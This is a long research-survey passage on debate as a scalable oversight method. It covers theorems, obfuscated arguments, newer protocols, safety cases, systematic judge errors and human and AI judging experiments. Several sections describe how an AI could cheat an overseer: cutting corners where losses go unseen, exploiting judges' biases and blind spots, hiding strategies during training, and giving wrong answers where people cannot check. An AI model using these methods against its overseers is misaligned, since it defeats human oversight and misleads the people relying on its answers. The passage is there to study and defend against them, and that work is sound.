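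How much an AI can gain depends on the overseer's learning rule and number of options. Deng and colleagues showed that an opponent cannot get more than its Stackelberg payoff from a learner with only two actions, so the limit here is 0.1. If the learner has more than two, for instance because the overseer can also choose a quick check, an opponent can sometimes get more from a "mean-based" learner, which almost always avoids actions that have clearly done worse so far. However many actions the learner has, an opponent never gets more than its Stackelberg payoff if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another, for any choice of replacements.

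In large games, the best way to steer a learner may be too hard to compute. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examine this question. This possible difficulty offers an overseer little reassurance in small games, where the schedule of 900 honest cases and 100 dishonest ones takes only a little arithmetic to work out.

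All of these guarantees for learners assume that the learner finds out the loss from each of its choices. An overseer who skips a check and never discovers the damage will record a loss of 0 instead of 10. Based on those records, not checking will always look better, so the AI can cut corners every time without the overseer's learning rule ever favoring a check.

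## What debate proofs assume about debaters and judge

In debate, a second AI system gains by pointing out the first system's mistakes, which is meant to help an overseer who would not find them alone. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems about when this leads to correct answers. The scope of each theorem depends on its solution concept, the computing power it allows the debaters, and its model of the judge.

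The solution concept determines whether an honest debater wins against every opponent or only against one who plays in a certain way. Computing power matters because a debater needs enough of it to carry out a winning strategy. The model of the judge specifies which questions the judge can answer and whether those answers can be wrong. In most protocols, one debater (the prover) defends an answer and the other (the challenger) attacks it.

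### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat that claim as an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, and that training can find something close to such an equilibrium.

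Their theorem concerns a mathematical version of this game in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such programs can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes solutions for the program to check, it can handle the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify. With two debaters, the verdict can depend on whether the prover has a statement that wins against every possible reply. Each further round adds another layer of this kind. With polynomially many rounds, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

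Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose the prover states how many primes lie below some 100-bit number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. The challenger names that half, the prover splits it again, and after about 100 rounds one number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether that last number is prime.

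The theorem's solution concept is strong because the debaters move in turn and see everything, so one side has a strategy that wins against any opponent, including one that predicts its every move. The weak point is that the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. To name the wrong half, the challenger needs to know how many primes that half contains, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps (about a million billion) for a 100-bit number. The theorem also assumes that the designer can choose a judge program to suit the problem and that this program never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

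### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but neither knows which one.

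Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number used as a challenge in cryptography, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and fast tests can show this without finding them. A dishonest debater claims there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the range again only repeats the problem. After many splits, a challenger who picks claims to challenge at random will almost always end up at a true one and lose.

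The judge cannot distrust every argument like this, because honest ones can look the same. An honest debater may also need a long chain of steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong without being able to say which. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the factoring trick. But for every physics question they were studying, they could construct an obfuscated argument with no such recognisable feature. In the honest arguments they wrote out for comparison, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual step to reach the right verdict.

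In the mathematical analogy, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the guarantee from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of claims with a short proof that a fast verifier can check using randomness. Debate then adds much less to what a debater could have written out alone. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument can be trusted only if random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols have tried both approaches.

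### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) keeps the argument short enough for the debaters to check in full. It models human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers any question in a single step. The prover writes out every step of its reasoning, including its predictions of human answers wherever the reasoning calls for human judgement. The challenger points to one step it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the prover wins if the step is correct.

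An honest challenger can find a false step by redoing the work. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest side needs time proportional to T log T, and it wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers at most one question, however long the reasoning is.

The paper also covers judges whose answers vary at random. The prover then states the probability that a human would say yes, the debaters jointly draw an answer from that probability, and the challenger may dispute the stated probability. The judge settles the dispute by sampling a fixed number of human answers. The guarantee has two parts, and the theorems about later protocols have the same form. Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct answer wins with high probability, and soundness means that an honest challenger defeats a wrong answer with high probability. Both hold whatever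 the opponent does, so neither requires the opponent to play an equilibrium strategy.

The drawback is that the prover must write down an argument in which a human could check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impractical. During training, an AI system may learn shortcuts that solve a problem in far fewer steps than a human-checkable argument needs. If the system takes a million steps, and each expands into a million human-checkable ones, the full argument has a trillion steps. A recursive protocol would expand only the step that the challenger disputes, so the prover would write about two million. But the challenger may not know which of the first million steps is false, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

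### Estimating the parts instead of refuting them

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, removes the need to find the flaw. The second debater, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The protocol draws a random answer from that probability and pays the prover a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
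2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for all their possible combinations of truth and falsehood.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. The prover gains if the new estimates differ from the earlier one in the direction it named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
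4. The prover picks a sub-claim, which becomes the main claim of the next round, with larger rewards.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the new estimates.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can report that one part is false and give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover can then pick any part, but it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth, so the prover gains very little from a hidden flaw.

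An honest prover is only sure to win if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Without stability, an estimator could be badly wrong about the main claim while only slightly wrong about each part, and the prover would gain little by exposing those errors. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional instead of marginal probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its current authors found and fixed the error.

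The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it has a stable argument with d levels of sub-claims. For any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium where it commits first and the estimator responds.

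This guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in two ways. First, soundness holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so a wrong answer to a particular question may go unpenalized. Second, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. The proof fixes the prover and then builds an estimator whose probabilities that prover cannot distinguish from the truth, so the same estimator may not be good enough if the prover changes its strategy. The construction also cannot be run in practice, because it requires the true answers at every step. It shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find one.

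The equilibrium must also be very exact. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, for example, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/256, in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to 1. To guarantee correct answers on more than 90% of questions, the theorem requires that neither debater can gain 0.00008 or more by deviating. It also allows at most one question in 12,800 to lack a stable argument, and at most one in 12,800 to have sub-claims the prover cannot answer. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, and milder ones might be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee if training stops at a looser approximate equilibrium.

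When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved this for the original examples. Irving agreed that the result left this open. Irving also said that the estimator must have access to whatever the prover knows, for instance because both are copies of one model. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

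### A protocol in which honesty is dominant

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the Stackelberg guarantee with a stronger one for the same class of stable arguments, using a simpler protocol. At each level, the prover breaks its claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. A rule fixed in advance combines these sub-answers. The prover loses at once if the result does not match its claim or is too sensitive to errors in the sub-answers. Otherwise the challenger picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the prover must defend its answer to that sub-claim at the next level. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question directly, and the prover wins if the judge agrees with it.

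In their example, an AI system doing social science claims that most of the published papers on a topic are sound and support a certain statistical assumption, and it lists two thirds of them as doing so. If the majority claim is false, at most half of the papers support the assumption, so at least a sixth of all papers must be wrongly listed. The challenger picks a paper at random from the listed two thirds. The chance that this paper is wrongly listed is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Ten independent picks would expose the lie about 94% of the time.

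Now suppose the system says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. If just one of those 50 entries were false, the majority would be overturned, and checking one at random would find the false entry only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore rejects the argument as too sensitive, without checking any of the papers.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each sub-claim i a weight t(i) of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

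minimise Σ t(i), subject to Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the members of every sensitive block.

The challenger picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's claim is false but its sub-answers support it, the false sub-answers must form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so if the total weight is at most ρ, the challenger picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

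For majority claims about 99 papers, this gives the following figures.

| Papers said to support the claim | False entries needed if the claim is false | Chance that one pick finds a false entry | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

An argument that needs all of its 99 steps to be true has a sensitivity of 99. Long chains of deduction therefore do badly. For mathematical sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

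Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. How far this holds depends on the case.

If the prover's answer is correct, and the prover can find and solve a decomposition that stays within the sensitivity limit at every level, it can win with certainty by answering everything truthfully. It passes both checks, it has correctly answered whichever sub-claim the challenger picks, and the judge agrees with it at the end. The win is certain, so no other strategy can be better.

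If the prover's answer is wrong, it can either fail one of the checks and lose immediately, or pass both and face at least a 1/ρ chance of having to defend a false sub-answer at the next level. It then faces the same choice again. Over d levels, the challenger catches it with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least one run in 64, so 293 runs are enough for the challenger to be 99% sure of catching a lie. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, checking the full tree would mean asking the judge 970,299 questions.

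The challenger's strategy of picking at random is not strictly dominant in a single run, because a challenger that knew a prover always hid its lies in the same place would do better by looking there. But after enough runs, random picking wins almost every time, so any other method could gain very little. Knowing the challenger's probabilities doesn't help the prover, provided it states its sub-answers before the draw and cannot predict the result. This protects the challenger in the same way it protected Hider in the coin game.

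The result does not cover correct answers that have no decomposition within the limit. Suppose the limit is 4 and 60 of the 99 papers really support the claim. A prover who truthfully reports 60 loses at once. A prover who reports 66 passes the check, and a single pick exposes the exaggeration only one time in eleven. Repeated runs would probably catch it eventually, but exaggerating is still the better response because the honest report is certain to lose. Honesty is therefore dominant only on questions where the prover can find a sufficiently robust argument.

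Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and the bottom-level questions are all different, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers to be right with probability 1 − ε. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, being right 99% of the time takes at least 63 answers. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree, talks to the prover as much as it likes and has an honest challenger's help. Whatever questions the checker tends to ask, changing some set of bottom-level answers that it seldom looks at would reverse the conclusion.

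The bound counts both the challenger's predictions of human judgement and the questions put to the judge. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to the judge because the challenger works through the rest. Classical proofs in complexity theory avoid limits of this kind by using the code of the computation being verified, but nobody has access to such code for human judgement.

### What a safety case would need besides a theorem

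Buhl and colleagues showed in 2025 how a debate theorem could fit into a full argument that an AI system is safe. They imagine an AI research agent inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre, which sends back something like a research paper and is then reset. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes few mistakes.
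3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because debate training continues.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes with the few errors that remain.

For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They then argue that effective sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows before the next reset. That argument fails if copies of the system can coordinate their errors across resets, or if a single bad action can cause disaster.

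To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal but impractical process that examines every argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge at the end of each branch. Debate must give nearly the same results as this process, and the process must lead to the truth. A theorem can help only with the first condition. The process could still go wrong if a debater used a term in different senses in different sub-claims, because a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. This cannot happen in the formal models, because every sub-claim is a fixed string with one right answer. Some true conclusions may also have no step-by-step argument. For example, a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may come from long experience.

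Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques support a strong argument of this kind. Exploration hacking, where a model holds strategies back during training, is still unsolved. They have no evidence yet that real research questions are stable, and no measure of how much systematic error in human judgement would be acceptable. They also relied on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished.

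Li and colleagues' protocol could remove the risk of exploration hacking for one of the two debaters. The challenger only has to measure sensitivity and pick at random, which an ordinary program could do without any training to manipulate. The prover is still a trained model, and training still has to lead it to the honest strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to be easier with a dominant strategy than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their paper contains no training experiments.

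### Judging debaters who are not at equilibrium

The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to the original form of debate because of what it requires of the judge's instructions. The instructions must make honesty the equilibrium, but they must also reward the right behaviour while the debaters are still far from that equilibrium. A human judge must also be able to follow the instructions whether the debaters are poor or good.

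Demski considered a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two at a time. A debater is supposed to support its total by stating the sum of each half, so that the opponent can attack whichever is wrong. Suppose the judge is honest, meaning that it votes for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Early in training, neither debater can reliably expose false sums, so stating the sums of the halves does little to convince the judge. Late in training, the judge has learned that the first debater is usually right, because it answers first and can choose the true answer. That debater can then win without supporting its answer, and any support it gave would only give the opponent something to attack. An honest judge therefore gives a poor training signal at the start and fails to maintain the equilibrium at the end.

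Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied that the judge should consider how much of the debate is left. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. If time remains and neither debater challenges the other's statements, the judge assumes that each could have defended them in a slightly shorter debate. A debater who supports its answer then beats one who does not. Christiano accepted that this assumption is false at the start of training and holds only in a weaker form even at the end. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested assigning one debater to argue "yes" and the other "no" in advance, so that the judge has no reason to trust one more than the other. Demski said that this would greatly reduce the problem.

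In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski pointed out that the PSPACE result assumes a perfect judge who is limited only in time. With a fallible judge, even a sound argument may have a rebuttal that seems convincing at first. Honesty can then be one equilibrium among many, and training may lead to another. Demski proposed giving a debater 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and taking away 2 if the opponent then rebuts that rebuttal, so that a debater with no honest reply would do better to concede. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that if convincing dishonest replies were always available, no judge could tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The case for debate therefore depends on such replies sometimes running out. Demski conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer the new scoring.

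The newer protocols avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the judge almost no discretion. The rules determine the winner, and the judge only answers a narrow question at the end. Li and colleagues' protocol also gives a useful signal far from equilibrium, because the challenger's chance of catching a false answer does not depend on its skill at finding flaws. But the signal can be weak, since a prover who lies as well as possible may lose only one debate in 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3.

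### A judge who is always right

A dominant-strategy proof needs no assumptions about how the other debater plays, but it still relies on the oracle. In Li and colleagues' model, the correct answer to a question at the bottom of the tree is by definition whatever the judge would say, and the correct answer to the main question follows from those answers. If the judge is mistaken about the world, the theorem still holds, but the prover then does best by giving the answer that follows from the judge's mistaken opinions.

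Low sensitivity gives some protection against scattered mistakes. If 80 of the 99 papers really support a claim, the judge could wrongly reject 30 of them and the majority would still be correct. But the guarantee against lying relies on many runs, and a prover loses if the judge disagrees with it even once. If the judge randomly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest prover would lose about 95% of the time over the 293 runs needed to catch a liar in the earlier example. Putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer would largely solve this.

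Asking several people would not solve systematic errors, because most of them would share those errors. If the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of false claim, a prover that can predict this may be able to build an argument whose false parts are all of that kind. Even if the challenger picks one of those parts every time, the judge will still rule for the prover.

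## Allowing for a debate judge's systematic errors

A designer must make assumptions about how often judges are wrong, and on which questions, to get a guarantee about the truth and not only about what follows from the judge's opinions.

### Errors that voting removes and errors it makes worse

Suppose there are two pools of judges, and every judge is wrong 20% of the time. In the first pool, each judge has a 20% chance of error on every question, independently of the others. In the second, the judges are always right on two thirds of the questions, but each has a 60% chance of error on the remaining third. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong.

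| Judges voting | First pool | Second pool | Second pool, hard third only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | 2% | 24% | 73% |
| 101 | almost never | 33% | 98% |

Voting nearly eliminates errors in the first pool but increases them in the second. Both results follow from Condorcet's jury theorem, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. As the number of independent judges grows, their majority becomes almost certain to be right if each judge is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. The last column applies when a debater can recognise the hard questions and steer every debate towards them.

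In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style can produce errors of this kind. They generated AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias, such as by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues applied it both to debaters accusing the real culprit and to debaters accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift measures how much the rewriting influenced judges, not how accurate their verdicts were. Too few people saw each technique to establish that any single one works.

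They also screened the rewritten debates on six AI models, and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The result therefore does not show how much style matters in an ordinary debate. But a predictive debater would similarly try out arguments on a model of the judge and use the ones that work.

### Letting the challenger overwrite some answers

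In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and works at the UK AI Security Institute, suggested building an allowance for systematic errors into the protocol. The designer assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. If μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

Pr[judge answers x wrongly] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

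The challenger then chooses a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. Whenever the judge is asked one of these questions, the challenger can replace the judge's answer with any other answer.

If the prover's claim is false and would succeed only because of the judge's mistakes, the challenger can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct them. The assumption ensures that these corrections fit within the allowance. If the claim is true, a dishonest challenger can overwrite correct answers, so the prover needs an argument that survives those changes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win at equilibrium if and only if it has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

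Suppose the claim is that most of 100 papers support some assumption, the judge only answers questions about individual papers, each equally likely to be asked about, and ε is 10%. If only 50 papers support the assumption, the judge might wrongly accept 10 more, but the challenger can reverse those 10 and the claim fails. If the claim is true, the judge might wrongly reject 10 supporting papers and the challenger might overwrite another 10, so the prover is sure of winning only if at least 71 papers support the assumption. To avoid ever accepting a false claim, the protocol may reject true claims with narrower majorities.

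Writing down the challenger's whole set of questions would take far too much space. Irving proposes saving a snapshot of the challenger at the start of the debate and asking this copy whether each question that comes up belongs to the set. Resetting the copy after every query keeps it from adapting its answers to the debate, and testing it on random questions from μ reveals whether it claims more than its allowed share of questions. But the copy must have worked out its strategy before the debate begins. Irving thought that building the set up gradually might help, but did not know how to do it. It is also unclear what the equilibrium looks like when the debaters have limited computing power, since the challenger can then use only sets that it can describe efficiently.

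### Ordinary questions and the questions that decide debates

The allowance depends on the distribution μ. Irving pointed out that μ could naturally be either the distribution of questions people ordinarily face or the distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. The two can be extremely different.

Suppose a judge answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. Of these questions, 200 are of one recognisable kind, such as comparisons of very small probabilities, and 80 of the 100 errors occur there. The judge is then wrong on 40% of the questions of that kind and on about 0.2% of the rest. If trained debaters steer the debate so that three quarters of the deciding questions are of the difficult kind, the judge's error rate on deciding questions is

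0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 0.2% ≈ 30%.

The judge is no worse than before, and tests on ordinary questions would still show a 1% error rate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same effect when AI agents do safety research, because optimisation pressure shifts their mistakes towards the kind that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Neither choice of μ solves the problem. If the allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, the challenger can correct all 100 errors, however often they come up in debates. But a dishonest challenger can use the same allowance to overwrite 100 answers to difficult questions. That is half of the answers in the area where the debate takes place, so few honest arguments would survive. If the allowance is a share of the deciding questions instead, it has to be 30%. In the example of the 100 papers, the judge might then wrongly reject 30 and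 the challenger might overwrite the judge's answers on another 30, so a prover could lose even if every paper supported its claim.

Designers can observe the second distribution by recording which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Whichever distribution they use, they still have to support the assumed limit on the judge's errors separately.

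### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the important questions have no known answers to check the judge's against. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time, for example, can sometimes provide more accurate answers, which can help to estimate ε if μ is known. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this was not a great option. The resulting ε may still be smaller than the judge's true error rate.

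Dai also compared the human judge to an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually halts, in a debate about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so the challenger can overwrite all the relevant ones within almost any allowance. The prover can then win only if it can prove its claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether the challenger chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question. In the snapshot version it does, since the debate starts with the question. The analogy suggests that the protocol will do worst on specialised questions that people seldom consider, which are often the ones where an overseer most needs help.

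A broader objection was that human judgement may not withstand much optimisation pressure in areas like philosophy, where it is hard to change people's minds once they have accepted a wrong argument. Irving mostly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions in a debate differ too much from familiar ones. Designers could also formalise parts of a subject so that the debate relies less on human answers. Dai doubted that anyone could quickly become confident in such a formalisation. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of ideal prediction, had both looked promising before people found serious flaws in them.

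Irving answered that flawed theories can be useful within known limits. Physicists noticed where Newton's mechanics broke down long before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. Debaters might similarly be able to convince a judge that a question lies outside a theory's range, even if they could not convince the judge of a better theory. This would limit what overseers could get from an AI, which might know the better theory but be unable to justify it to them. Irving thought this limit would be acceptable only if success did not depend on having the better theory, which it might in a contest between several AI systems.

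Another participant in the discussion argued that some questions, such as those in ethics, have no true answer that could be found with a lot of computation. An error rate is hard to define for these questions, so a limit on it would not help.

### Judges with different blind spots

If nobody knows where a judge's errors lie, one response is to use a jury of several judges who are unlikely to share them. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued for such juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a theoretical argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.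 Voudouris, Witte and Akata also warned that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve it, and that juries should be assessed on the worst claims a debater can reach rather than on average claims.

A diverse jury can greatly reduce the average error rate without improving the worst case. Suppose each judge is reliably wrong on 10% of questions. If three judges have the same blind spot, a jury of three is also wrong on 10%. If their blind spots are independent, a majority of the three is wrong on only 2.8% of questions, and a majority of seven is wrong on about 0.3%. A debater who can find the remaining questions and bring the debate to them still wins every time, so a diverse jury protects the overseer by making those questions rarer and harder to find.

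The voting rule also matters. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, studies panels of AI judges that score answers and shows that a single corrupted judge can bias a simple average of their scores by any amount. Under majority voting, each judge has only one vote, so a debater has to persuade more than half of the jury.

### What happened when people judged debates

Carro and colleagues tested debate and juries on 100 disputed statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, and non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which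 was right half the time. The experiments used 507 human judgments.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate are statistically significant. The confidence-weighted vote was the most accurate, but it was already about three points ahead before anyone had read a debate, and debate added 19.4 points to both kinds of vote. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results by regrouping individual judgments from the other experiments, so these results are not a separate test.

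Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still a weak signal. If every judge independently had a 57.6% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time. If most judges are wrong on some questions, even that many would not be enough. Confidence helps somewhat to identify the reliable judgments. Among people who judged alone or in discussion groups, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

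Groups that discussed a debate after reading it did not become more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* reports a compatible result from an experiment with criminal cases, in which panels of three made fewer errors than individuals but did not need to deliberate on every case.

AI judges gained much less. Without any instilled belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the better models already knew most of the answers and that the small ones could not evaluate the arguments. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also found that debate improved an AI judge's decisions only if the judge was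 capable enough.

Deliberation raised the accuracy of AI panels only when they were diverse. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In the uniform panels, minority judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In the diverse panels, those with the wrong answer gave in more often (27.8% against 11.1%). Because the diverse panels varied both the model and the persona, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among diverse AI judges, the arrangement that the argument for juries most directly supports.

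The debaters in this study were not predictive agents. Carro and colleagues did not train them against the judges, assigned them the statements they had to defend, and did not tell them what each judge already believed. A debater that knew a judge's beliefs could tailor its arguments to them, and one that could choose its claims could look for those on which the jurors' errors overlap. Training gives debaters a reason to do both, and in the experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters did learn to exploit a judge. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to capable debaters that are not trying to exploit them specifically.

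### Judges who already know what the AI thinks

Overseers often see an AI's answer before they check it, and this can affect how they check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then saw the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, half of them with research suggestions from the same model.

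The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while the model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. When the model was wrong, doing research made participants more confident in its answer on average. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

Some of that could be sound reasoning. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 81%. An ideal reasoner would therefore become more confident in 70% of the wrong answers. But confidence in the other 30% would fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would drop from 75% to about 57%. Among Recchia and colleagues' participants, average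 confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to searches that found nothing. However, the model gave wrong answers to only twelve questions, and the available evidence may have been misleading for some of them.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often, and those who exchanged none did best. This would make sense if participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time will get 85% of the questions right (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75) without detecting any of the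 model's errors. An AI that could predict which questions such a person could not answer could give wrong answers to them without being caught. The experiment's second task, about long stories that participants did not have time to read, did not show the same pattern.

AI judges can have a similar problem. Carro and colleagues instilled true or false beliefs in panels of three Claude judges and found that reading the same debate arguments reinforced both. Accuracy rose from 91% to 97% for judges with true beliefs and fell from 11% to 4% for those with false beliefs.

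Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and expert judges might do better than freelancers on law and surgery. But their results show that simple deference to the model is a demanding baseline, which a protocol should beat. Designers should also test protocols on judges who already know or suspect the model's answer.

### A correct verdict that serves another aim

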